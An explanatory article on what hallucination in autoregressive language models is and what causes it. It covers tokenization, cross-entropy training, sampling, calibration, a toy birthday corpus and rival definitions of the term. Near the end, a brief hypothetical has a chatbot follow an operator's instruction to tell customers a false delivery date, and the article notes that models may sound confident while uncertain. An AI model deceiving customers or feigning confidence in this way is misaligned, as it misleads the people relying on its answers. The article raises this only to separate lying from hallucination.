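# Hallucination in autoregressive transformers: what it is and what causes it

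## How an autoregressive transformer writes text

An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Most large language models work this way, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is fluent, specific and unfounded, such as a plausible but made-up date, reference or book title. Researchers call such output hallucination.

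In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). None of the chatbots searched the web, and all three gave the wrong title and year. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002). DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007).

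These answers are wrong but have the right form. Each gives a plausible title for a computer science thesis, a well-known American university and a year in the right decade, and ChatGPT named the correct university. Newer models still make errors of this kind. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials are not PGGB. The way these systems produce text largely explains how they can give an answer that has the right form but is false.

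### Tokens and the chain rule

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), the most common pair in the string "abcababc" is "ab", and replacing it with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On real text, frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare names tend to be split into several.

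The network receives a number for each token, not the letters inside it, which explains some odd mistakes. For example, a tokenizer may split DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in that word, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

Write x for a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, and so on. A language model assigns a probability p̂(x) to every possible text, and an autoregressive model does so through the chain rule of probability:

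p̂(x) = ∏ p̂(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

In words, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This factorization is exact for any distribution over texts, but the model has to estimate each factor, and the hat marks the estimate. Without the hat, p stands for the training distribution, from which the training data come. Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of p as defined by all the text currently available on Earth. This means p describes what people write, including their errors. Developers collect a very large sample of this text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models.

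### From context to probabilities

A transformer turns each token of the context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. Its central operation, attention, lets each token's vector draw on earlier ones. For each token, the network computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into proportions, and mixes the values accordingly. The vector at the end of "The title of Adam Kalai's dissertation is" can therefore include information from the name and the word "dissertation". Between attention steps, smaller networks transform each vector separately. The parameters, or weights, of all these operations are fixed once training ends. They store what the model has retained of its training text, such as grammar, the link between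 Carnegie Mellon and computer science, and Einstein's birthday, as associations of varying strength spread through the network. Unlike a database, which returns an empty result when a record is missing, a transformer always produces a prediction, because it runs the same arithmetic for every context.

That prediction starts as a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example with the context "The dog chased" and a three-word vocabulary. Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

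### Training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the weights to bring p̂ close to p. The cross-entropy loss measures how close they are. It is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p, and it is lowest when p̂ = p. Because the chain rule makes p̂(x) a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the loss of a text is the sum of the losses of its tokens. If the training text continues "The dog chased" with "cat", the loss at that position is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If it continues with "car", the loss is about 2.31. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to give more probability to the tokens that occurred.

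This formula has no term for whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Training adjusts the weights in the same way for a false sentence on a web page as for a true one.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, not from its own earlier predictions. If the text continues with "car" but the model gives "cat" a higher probability, the algorithm records the loss of 2.31 and then has the model predict the next token after "The dog chased car". Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing. It is efficient because the whole text is available in advance, so the network can compute its predictions for every position in parallel. When the finished model generates text, there is no true continuation to supply,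 so its own tokens become the context for the next ones. This mismatch between training and generation is known as exposure bias.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by post-training. They commonly train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. With human feedback, as Krishnamurthy describes it, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers tune the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward directly.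 All three chatbots in the dissertation example had gone through post-training, so pretraining alone cannot fully explain their answers.

### Choosing the next token

A trained model assigns a probability to every token, and a decoding method then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same output, which Barolo describes as prone to repetition. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "cat" in about 66 runs out of 100 and "car" in about 10.

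Most systems sample from an adjusted distribution. They usually adjust it with temperature, a number τ that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At τ = 0.5, "cat" rises from 0.66 to 0.86, and at τ = 2 it falls to 0.50. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46, but the formula gives the values here.) As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. According to *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026), language models in practice do not simply take the most probable token, so some randomness is part of ordinary operation.

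### Calibration

Calibration is the standard test of whether probabilities can be trusted, and it comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if answers with a probability of 20% are right about 20% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities.

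Calibration requires only that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards calibration, because if the model systematically gives some group of texts too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower its loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so.

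### A toy corpus of birthdays

A very small example shows how these parts combine to produce a false statement. Suppose the entire training corpus consists of eight sentences about six people:

- Ana's birthday is 3 May. (twice)
- Emil's birthday is 9 January. (twice)
- Chen's birthday is 3 May.
- Boris's birthday is 14 March.
- Dalia's birthday is 22 October.
- Farah's birthday is 30 July.

To keep the arithmetic easy, treat each date as a single token.

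Each of the eight sentences has a name, the words "birthday is", a date and a full stop, in that order. The model therefore has eight examples of this form, and would have millions in a real corpus. But Boris's date appears in only one sentence and Ana's in two, and Ana's birthday doesn't help predict Boris's. A network with enough parameters can still memorize all six dates. Given "Ana's birthday is", it puts nearly all its probability on 3 May, and greedy decoding and sampling both print the correct date.

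Now give it "Goran's birthday is". The corpus never mentions Goran, so there are no counts to consult. A neural network produces a distribution anyway, by treating the new name much like the names it was trained on. The simplest assumption is that it falls back on how often each date occurs after any name:

| Date | Times in corpus | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
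| 3 May | 3 | 38% | 56% |
| 9 January | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 14 March | 1 | 13% | 6% |
| 22 October | 1 | 13% | 6% |
| 30 July | 1 | 13% | 6% |

Greedy decoding prints "Goran's birthday is 3 May." It does so on every run, and a user who repeats the question as a check will find the answer reassuringly stable. Sampling at temperature 1 prints 3 May in three runs out of eight, 9 January in two, and one of the other dates in the rest. Lowering the temperature makes the output more uniform without adding any information about Goran. Neither method prints "I don't know", because no sentence in the corpus goes on that way after "birthday is". (A real network would leave a sliver of probability on every other token, since softmax never outputs exactly zero.)

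Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Sampling from a nearly flat distribution would produce scattered answers like these, though three attempts are too few to establish that this was the cause. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and that date appears many times in the training data.

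With a large and varied training corpus, a model would assign each day of the year a probability close to 1/365 of being an unknown person's birthday. These probabilities are calibrated, because each date is right about that often, but any date the model prints will still be wrong about 364 times out of 365. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could do because the photographs contain no pattern to learn. Spelling and grammar do have patterns, so the same model can write a correctly spelled, grammatical sentence containing an invented date. Kalai and colleagues use this contrast to derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate.

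The dissertation titles fit the same explanation. A training corpus contains many thesis titles and many associations between computer scientists and universities, but perhaps only a handful of pages that give the title of Kalai's thesis. This is an interpretation of the outputs, because nobody has traced those three answers through the weights of the models that produced them.

Goran's sentence also shows that fluency, support and truth are separate properties of a text. "Goran's birthday is 3 May" is fluent because it is well formed and reads like any other sentence of its kind. It is unsupported because the corpus doesn't contain his date of birth. If he happens to have been born on 3 May, the sentence is true but still unsupported. Conversely, if Boris was born on 15 March but the corpus misprints the date as 14 March, then "Boris's birthday is 14 March" is fluent and supported by the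 corpus, but false. Researchers agree that hallucinated text is fluent, but disagree about whether its defect is a lack of support or a lack of truth. Those who define it as a lack of support also disagree about which text should have provided that support.

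## What researchers mean by hallucination

### Translations detached from their source

Research on hallucinated text began in machine translation, where the source sentence is clearly the text that should support the output. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) reported that translation networks sometimes produced output "completely untethered from the source material" and called such output hallucinations. (Later papers usually cite this work as Lee et al., after Katherine Lee, one of its authors.) The word is older, and according to *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026), which follows Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), it came from computer vision, where image generators produced pictures with distorted or invented objects.

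One way to find these translations is to make a small change to a source sentence and see whether the translation changes drastically. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a version of this test on a transformer that translated German into English. They first checked that the network translated a sentence passably, by measuring how much wording the output shared with a human translation. They then put one common word in front of the German sentence and had the network translate it again. They counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost no wording in common with the old one, so nobody had to judge what either translation meant.

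Raunak and colleagues tried 30 words on 100 sentences that the network had memorized and on 100 random sentences from its training data. They treated a sentence as memorized if networks translated it much better when they had trained on it than when they had not. At least one of the 30 words triggered a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences, but in only one of the random ones. With a cruder measure of memorization, which counted only exact matches with the human translation, the counts were 8 memorized sentences and 4 random ones.

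This test misses hallucinations that occur without any provocation. Raunak and colleagues therefore added a category of "natural" hallucinations, which they divided into detached and oscillatory. A detached hallucination is fluent but has nothing to do with the source. Given a German sentence about the need for more rigorous inspections, one network wrote "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and went on about the privilege of fighting. An oscillatory hallucination also repeats itself. Given a sentence about pizza production reaching 30 million in 1995, a network wrote a rambling sentence about the United States that contains "has been in the" three times. Both examples come from an experiment in which the researchers had mixed wrongly paired sentences into the training data of four of the five networks, at about 12% of the total, so they don't show how often an ordinary translation system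 fails.

### Summaries that add to their source

A translation keeps all of its source's content, but a summary leaves most of it out and rephrases the rest, which makes it harder to tell when a summary has departed from the document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020 Maynez and colleagues counted any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if that part is true. This strict rule is practical because people read a summary to find out what a document contains, and a checker can apply the rule using only the document, without knowing the subject.

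A survey by Ji and colleagues (2023) then made it standard to also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor refutes. Šekrst repeats two examples from the survey. If an article says that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic, even though the added statement may well be true.

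### The world as the reference

Chatbots often answer questions without a source document. The question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" supports neither the real title nor an invented one, so under the definition used for summaries, every answer would be an extrinsic hallucination. Researchers therefore needed something other than the input to compare answers with.

Many researchers also count conflicts with facts about the world as hallucination. Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". According to *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), later authors broadened what counts as the "source". Huang and colleagues (2023) extended the definition to conflicts with "verifiable real-world facts", and Zhang and colleagues (2023) to conflicts with "established world knowledge". In this wider sense,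 hallucination includes any fluent falsehood, whether or not the model had a text to work from. More recently, researchers have applied the word to agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that says it is clicking the "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

The wider sense covers the errors that most users worry about, but it also leads people to use one word for quite different measurements. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean for a technique to reduce hallucinations by 40%. The figure could mean that summaries add fewer unsupported sentences or that answers contain fewer false dates, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

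### Three recent definitions

Bang and colleagues responded by narrowing the word again. Their definition compares the output only with what the model had access to, its training data and its input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, including when the input merely fails to support it. Agreement with the world is a separate property, factuality, which has to be measured against an outside authority.

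The new definitions keep Ji and colleagues' labels but move the boundary between them. Ji and colleagues classified the unsupported summary sentence about Chinese vaccine trials as extrinsic. Under the HalluLens definition it is intrinsic, because the model was supposed to draw on the article and the article does not support it. Readers comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

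Liu and colleagues took the opposite course and tried to write one definition that would contain all the others. They argue that every use of the word assumes some account of what is true, and that researchers should state it. Their definition has four parts:

- The reference world model, W, is the account of what is true for the task. Formally it consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue), and rules about which combinations can occur. In practice it can be a document, a database, a web page or a simulation.
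- The view function, V, picks out the part of W that the model can see for a given input.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source prevails when two of them disagree.
- The truth function, T, labels a claim as true, false or unknown, given W, P and the input.

Let x be the input, y the output, and C(y) the set of separate factual claims in y that a user can observe. Then y hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if

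T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. Here W is the official record of the prizes and other reliable facts. The model has no access to any of this while generating its answer, so V is empty. The claim about the novels' themes is true, but the claim that Murakami won is false because the winner was Jon Fosse. One false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

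Kalai and colleagues needed a definition they could use in proofs. They divide the set of all plausible texts into errors and valid texts, and count "I don't know" as valid. A hallucination is an error in this sense, a plausible falsehood, and the error rate is the total probability that the model's distribution p̂ gives to errors. They don't say how to classify hard cases, because their proofs work with any dividing line.

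### Seven test cases

The definitions agree on the dissertation titles, which were false and presumably had no support in the training data, but differ on less ordinary cases. Bang and colleagues classify the outdated Olympics answer and the bookshop in the table below, and Liu and colleagues discuss Sherlock Holmes's address. The other verdicts come from applying the wording of each definition. The last column assumes that "error" means a statement that is false when the model makes it.

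| Case | HalluLens: training data or input | Liu and colleagues: reference world | Kalai and colleagues: set of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, and answers Tokyo | No | Yes if the reference is the world in 2024, no if it is a snapshot from 2023 | Yes |
| Asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, a model describes its unique collections | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, if the reference rules out such a shop | Yes |
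| A passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address | Yes, intrinsic | Yes if the passage prevails over world knowledge, otherwise no | Left open |
| A summary adds a true fact that the article lacks | Yes, intrinsic | No, unless the rules treat the article as complete | No |
| A model repeats the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes, if the reference is the real world | Yes |
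| A model guesses Goran's birthday and happens to be right | Yes, extrinsic | No | No |
| A user asks for a short story, and the model invents a town | Left open | No, if the reference is the world of the story | Left open |

The definitions come close to agreeing only on the bookshop example, and even there the definition of Liu and colleagues needs an added rule. It counts false claims as hallucinations but ignores unknown ones. In one of their own examples, a model describes Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital, so the claim that its capital is Freedstadt is false, while the claim that it has two million inhabitants is unknown. By the same reasoning, if a directory of Hong Kong bookshops doesn't list Storyhouse, the model's description of the shop is unknown unless someone adds the rule that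 the directory is complete. Liu and colleagues include a rule of this type for the payment page, where they treat the buttons in the page's code as the only ones.

The true fact missing from the article exposes the same gap and puts the claim of unification in doubt. Maynez and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if the article didn't support it. For Liu and colleagues, lack of support isn't enough, because a statement that the article neither supports nor contradicts is unknown. They could reach the same classification as Maynez and colleagues by stipulating that anything absent from the article is false, and their own summarization example does describe the article as complete. But the truth function would then have to label a true sentence "false" because the article omitted it. A definition with a separate label for unsupported claims would fit the summarization research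 better.

Under the HalluLens definition, the outdated Olympics answer is not a hallucination, because the model correctly reproduced its training data and the facts changed after that data was collected. Bang and colleagues exclude such answers deliberately, since the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it has no information prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, so answering the Olympics question correctly requires giving the model access to current documents. The distinction is useful to developers, although users get a wrong answer in both cases.

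Popular misconceptions are a harder problem for this approach. Bang and colleagues state that output is not hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. Web-scale training data include astrology columns, satire and conspiracy theories, so many false statements have support somewhere if the rule is applied literally. The false statements that still count as hallucinations are mostly about obscure or invented things. A stricter rule could consider how common a claim is in the training data, not only whether it occurs, but researchers would then have to decide what it means to depart from a distribution of texts.

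The lucky guess matters to anyone studying causes. In the toy corpus of birthdays, the model produced Goran's date by the same process whether or not he was born on 3 May. A definition based on support groups lucky and unlucky guesses together, which suits a study of that process. If the definition is based on truth, the two are separated by whether the date happens to be right. That has nothing to do with the model, but it is all that matters to someone who only needs to know whether a particular answer is safe to use.

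Defining hallucination in terms of claims helps with requested fiction. Liu and colleagues apply their test to factual assertions, and a storyteller who invents a town asserts nothing about real geography. If the reference is the story itself, their definition still covers a character who dies in one chapter and reappears without explanation in the next. The HalluLens definition applies to any "generation", so on a literal reading almost every original story would be a hallucination, which Bang and colleagues surely don't intend. Some definitions deliberately extend beyond factual claims. Šekrst cites one by Dziri and colleagues (2023) that includes opinions and emotions that go beyond the source material, and mentions that Bing's chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, which is hard to assess with a test for false factual claims.

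### What an outsider can check

Bang and colleagues present it as an advantage that their reference, the training data, is internal to the model. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, and people disagree about who that should be on controversial questions, whereas the training data are a fixed collection of text. However, developers of leading models generally keep their training data secret, so an outsider who suspects an extrinsic hallucination cannot check whether the data support the output.

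HalluLens gets around this with two substitutes. For questions that a model should be able to answer, the benchmark draws on Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. For questions that no model should be able to answer, it invents entities and checks whether the model declines. The invented entities work well because one can be fairly sure that no training data describe them. Wikipedia is a weaker substitute because it is also a standard reference for factuality, so checking answers against it gives much the same result as measuring truth would. The benchmark passes a lucky guess, contrary to the definition, and fails an outdated answer if the page is newer than the training data.

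The other two definitions don't require access to the training data. Anyone can apply Liu and colleagues' definition once W and P are public. It works best in artificial worlds such as chess, where a program can use the position of every piece to label the claim "White can capture Black's queen in one move" as true or false without a human judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no complete W exists for open questions about the real world, and they recommend a bounded reference with a version number, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. The test then measures consistency with the snapshot, including any mistakes in it. Kalai and colleagues' definition raises the same issue in practice, because somebody has to write the answer key that determines the set of errors.

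Checkers also have to decide what the claims are. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and their definition excludes it unless the model gives a number that could turn out wrong, such as 70%. Even then, a single case is weak evidence, because calibration can only be measured over many predictions.

Definitions of hallucination matter in practice because a method that is good at detecting invented facts may be poor at detecting unfaithful summaries. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, many of them based on token probabilities. They used three HalluLens tasks and RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked every passage that the supplied documents did not support. Estimated uncertainty was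 often only weakly linked to hallucination, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably from one task to another. The three models tested (two versions of Llama 2 and a Mistral model) were small and several years old, so the exact rankings may not hold for current systems.

### Why fluency is part of the concept

Most researchers would hesitate to call a string of random characters a hallucination, although none of the formal tests above measures fluency directly and Raunak and colleagues allowed a natural hallucination to be "fluent or otherwise". Kalai and colleagues exclude such strings by considering only plausible texts. Liu and colleagues say the word now commonly means fluent content that is factually wrong.

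Readers can see that something has gone wrong when a sentence is garbled, but not when it is well formed and gives a title, a university and a year, even if those details are false. Among people, such detail is usually a sign of reliability. Someone who can state the title and year of a stranger's dissertation has probably looked them up, whereas a language model can produce the same detail without a source.

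Experiments with users support this explanation. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that its communication scientists found people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This suggests that good style can make up for mistakes, but because the systems differed in both style and accuracy, it doesn't show that users failed to notice them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a related study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more its users trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Being conversational is not quite the same as being fluent, since an encyclopedia article can be fluent without being chatty. In both studies, though,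 people gave credit for a quality of the writing that had no bearing on whether it was true.

### The dispute over the word

Many researchers and philosophers dislike the term. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a corresponding object, as when a person hears voices in an empty room. An article in The Wire Science calls the analogy misleading because a language model has no sense impressions and no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Šekrst notes that human hallucinations involve perception and mental states, whereas language models produce outputs through probabilistic mechanisms. The term also suggests an abnormal episode, but a transformer does the same arithmetic whether it produces an invented birthday or Einstein's real one.

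"Confabulation" is the most common alternative term. Neurologists use it for patients with memory disorders who fill the gaps with invented recollections, without intending to deceive and often without noticing. This resembles the way a model supplies a date for an unknown name, and the term doesn't refer to perception as "hallucination" does. Even Bang and colleagues, who keep "hallucination", write that the model in the bookshop example "begins confabulating". But the comparison implies a damaged memory that once worked, and it fits poorly when the correct text is in the model's input, as when a summary gives the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine.

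Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in a 2024 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* (reported in Dolan, *Scholars*, PsyPost, 2024). They follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for statements made without caring whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to lead others away from it. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind.

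This argument has some force, since the pretraining loss has no term for truth. But the description applies to everything a model writes, true or false, so it cannot replace a word meant to pick out the bad outputs. (Hicks and colleagues would accept that it applies to everything, and regard this as the point.) Models are also not equally indifferent to truth in all circumstances. When developers use a program to check mathematical answers and reward the correct ones, training does depend on correctness. Base models can also be well calibrated, though a defender of the term can reply that calibration is a by-product of predicting text and doesn't amount to caring about the truth. That disagreement is about what caring involves, and measuring the output won't settle it.

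Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms because each borrows a metaphor from the human mind. They point out that chatbots work by detecting probabilistic patterns in their training data, which makes them prone to factual mistakes. "Mistake" is more neutral, but it also covers misspellings and bad arithmetic, and it leaves out true but unsupported sentences in a summary. Liu and colleagues think replacing "hallucination" is unrealistic because the word is too well established. Most technical papers do still use it, which does little harm when they specify the reference. The objections carry more weight in public discussion, where people often don't specify it.

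Hallucination differs from lying, which usually means asserting something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The definitions of hallucination compare an output with a reference and do not mention belief or intention. This makes them easier to apply, but they cannot distinguish hallucinations from lies. For example, if an operator instructs a chatbot to give customers a false delivery date and it does so, the date is a plausible falsehood and a false claim about the reference world. It therefore meets Liu and colleagues' formal condition and belongs in Kalai and colleagues' set of errors.

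Liu and colleagues would like to exclude some cases of this type. In their discussion, they reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and set apart those in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident anyway. Their formal condition does not exclude these errors, because it depends only on the claims in the output. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. A researcher needs evidence beyond the false sentence to tell ignorance from deception. One way to get it is to ask the same question in other settings, with no instruction or incentive to answer falsely. If the chatbot then gives the right delivery date every time, a lack of information does not explain the wrong one.

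## What it means to depart from the training distribution

A common explanation of hallucination is that the model has departed from its training distribution. But the phrase can mean at least four things:

- New wording: the exact sentence does not occur in the training corpus.
- Leaked probability: the model gives probability to a text to which p gives none.
- Unsupported claim: nothing in the corpus supports what the sentence asserts.
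- Unfamiliar prompt: the input is unlike the contexts the model met in training.

The sentence "Goran's birthday is 3 May", which the model generated after training on the toy corpus, helps to distinguish new wording, unsupported claims and unfamiliar prompts. The wording is new only because of the name, since "birthday is 3 May" occurs three times in the corpus. The claim is unsupported. The prompt is partly familiar, because the pattern appeared many times in training but the name never did.

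Whether probability has leaked depends on p, which covers more sentences than the corpus. Suppose p covers every correct birthday sentence, including many that are not in the sample of eight. If Goran was born in August, p gives the printed sentence no probability, and all of the 38% that the model assigns to 3 May after his name has leaked. If he was born on 3 May, the sentence has some probability under p, so the model's guess is within the distribution.

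The sentence's form is therefore typical of the corpus, and only its pairing of name and date departs from it. Leaked probability and unsupported claims come closest to what researchers mean by hallucination, while an unfamiliar prompt may cause it.

Probability counts as leaked only if the model gives it to a sentence whose probability under p is exactly zero. Hardly any sentence meets this condition if p describes everything people write, including jokes, lies and typing errors. Kalai and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming, for their proofs, that the training distribution contains no errors. Under that assumption, any probability the model gives to a false statement has leaked, and the statement can have no grounding in the training data.

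### New wording is normal

People constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, give the example of a sentence about a pond in Parc Lafontaine filled with Diet Coke. The sentence has probably never occurred in any sample of English, but it is far more probable than a string that begins "Certain nak indicate liberationing". A good language model must assign reasonable probabilities to a vast number of sentences missing from its training corpus.

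Most of what models write is new in this sense. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the whole training corpus of Pythia-12B, an open model, for every sequence of tokens in 500 documents the model had generated. They found that 93% of the ten-token sequences and 99% of the 100-token sequences were absent from the corpus. For text that people wrote after the corpus was collected, the figures were 98% and 100%, so the model copied somewhat more than people do. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token sequences to 71%.

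Newer and larger models behave similarly. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models with their full training corpora, the largest of which has about 6 trillion tokens. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, the longest stretch that an output shared with the corpus averaged 13 to 18 tokens. At most three outputs in 10,000 were at least 50 tokens long and copied in full from a training document. The models copied more when they had no prompt or only a single common word, but most of that text was licences, code and templates.

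Exact matching treats a paraphrase as new, so Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared meanings instead in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They turned passages into vectors and measured how close each output was to its nearest neighbour in the corpus. They warn that such a measure could "conflate creativity with hallucination", because nonsense is also missing from the training data. When they compared subjects such as mathematics and rewriting, they kept only the outputs that passed a test of correctness. A false output can also score as close to the corpus. "Boris's birthday is 15 March" is almost identical to a sentence in the toy corpus but contradicts it.

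### How the loss lets probability leak

Suppose a model gives Boris's correct date, 14 March, a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the 364 wrong dates. The training text continues with 14 March, so the loss at that position is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0. The loss is therefore very low even though the model, sampled at temperature 1, prints a wrong date one time in five.

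If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct version of each of ten facts in a 300-token biography, its uncertainty about them adds 2.2 nats to the total loss, or less than 0.01 nats per token. But if the model samples each fact independently, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The loss penalizes wrong dates so lightly because it is an average over texts drawn from p. Wrong dates never occur in those texts, so the formula has no term for them. They raise the loss only because probabilities must sum to one, so any probability given to wrong dates is taken from the right one. If a model moves a share ε of its probability to texts that have zero probability under p, and otherwise matches p exactly, its loss rises by −ln(1 − ε), whether those texts contain plausible dates or random characters.

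The quantity Σ p̂(x) ln(p̂(x)/p(x)) averages over the model's own texts instead of the training texts, and it is infinite if the model gives any probability to a text for which p(x) = 0. Developers cannot train on it directly, because they would need to know p(x) for each text the model writes, and they have only a sample from p.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the cross-entropy penalty for a word that does occur grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. A model that cannot tell exactly which continuations are impossible therefore does better if it leaves a little probability on all of them.

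To see how strong this incentive is, suppose the model has a best guess for each of many people's birthdays, and 80% of the guesses are right. When a guess is wrong, the true birthday is equally likely to be any of the other 364 days.

| Probability on the best guess | Average loss | Wrong dates when sampling at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.68 nats | 36% |
| 0.999 | 2.56 nats | 20% |

Training favours the hedged model in the first row, although that model produces more wrong dates. It sometimes samples a wrong date even when it gives the correct date the highest probability.

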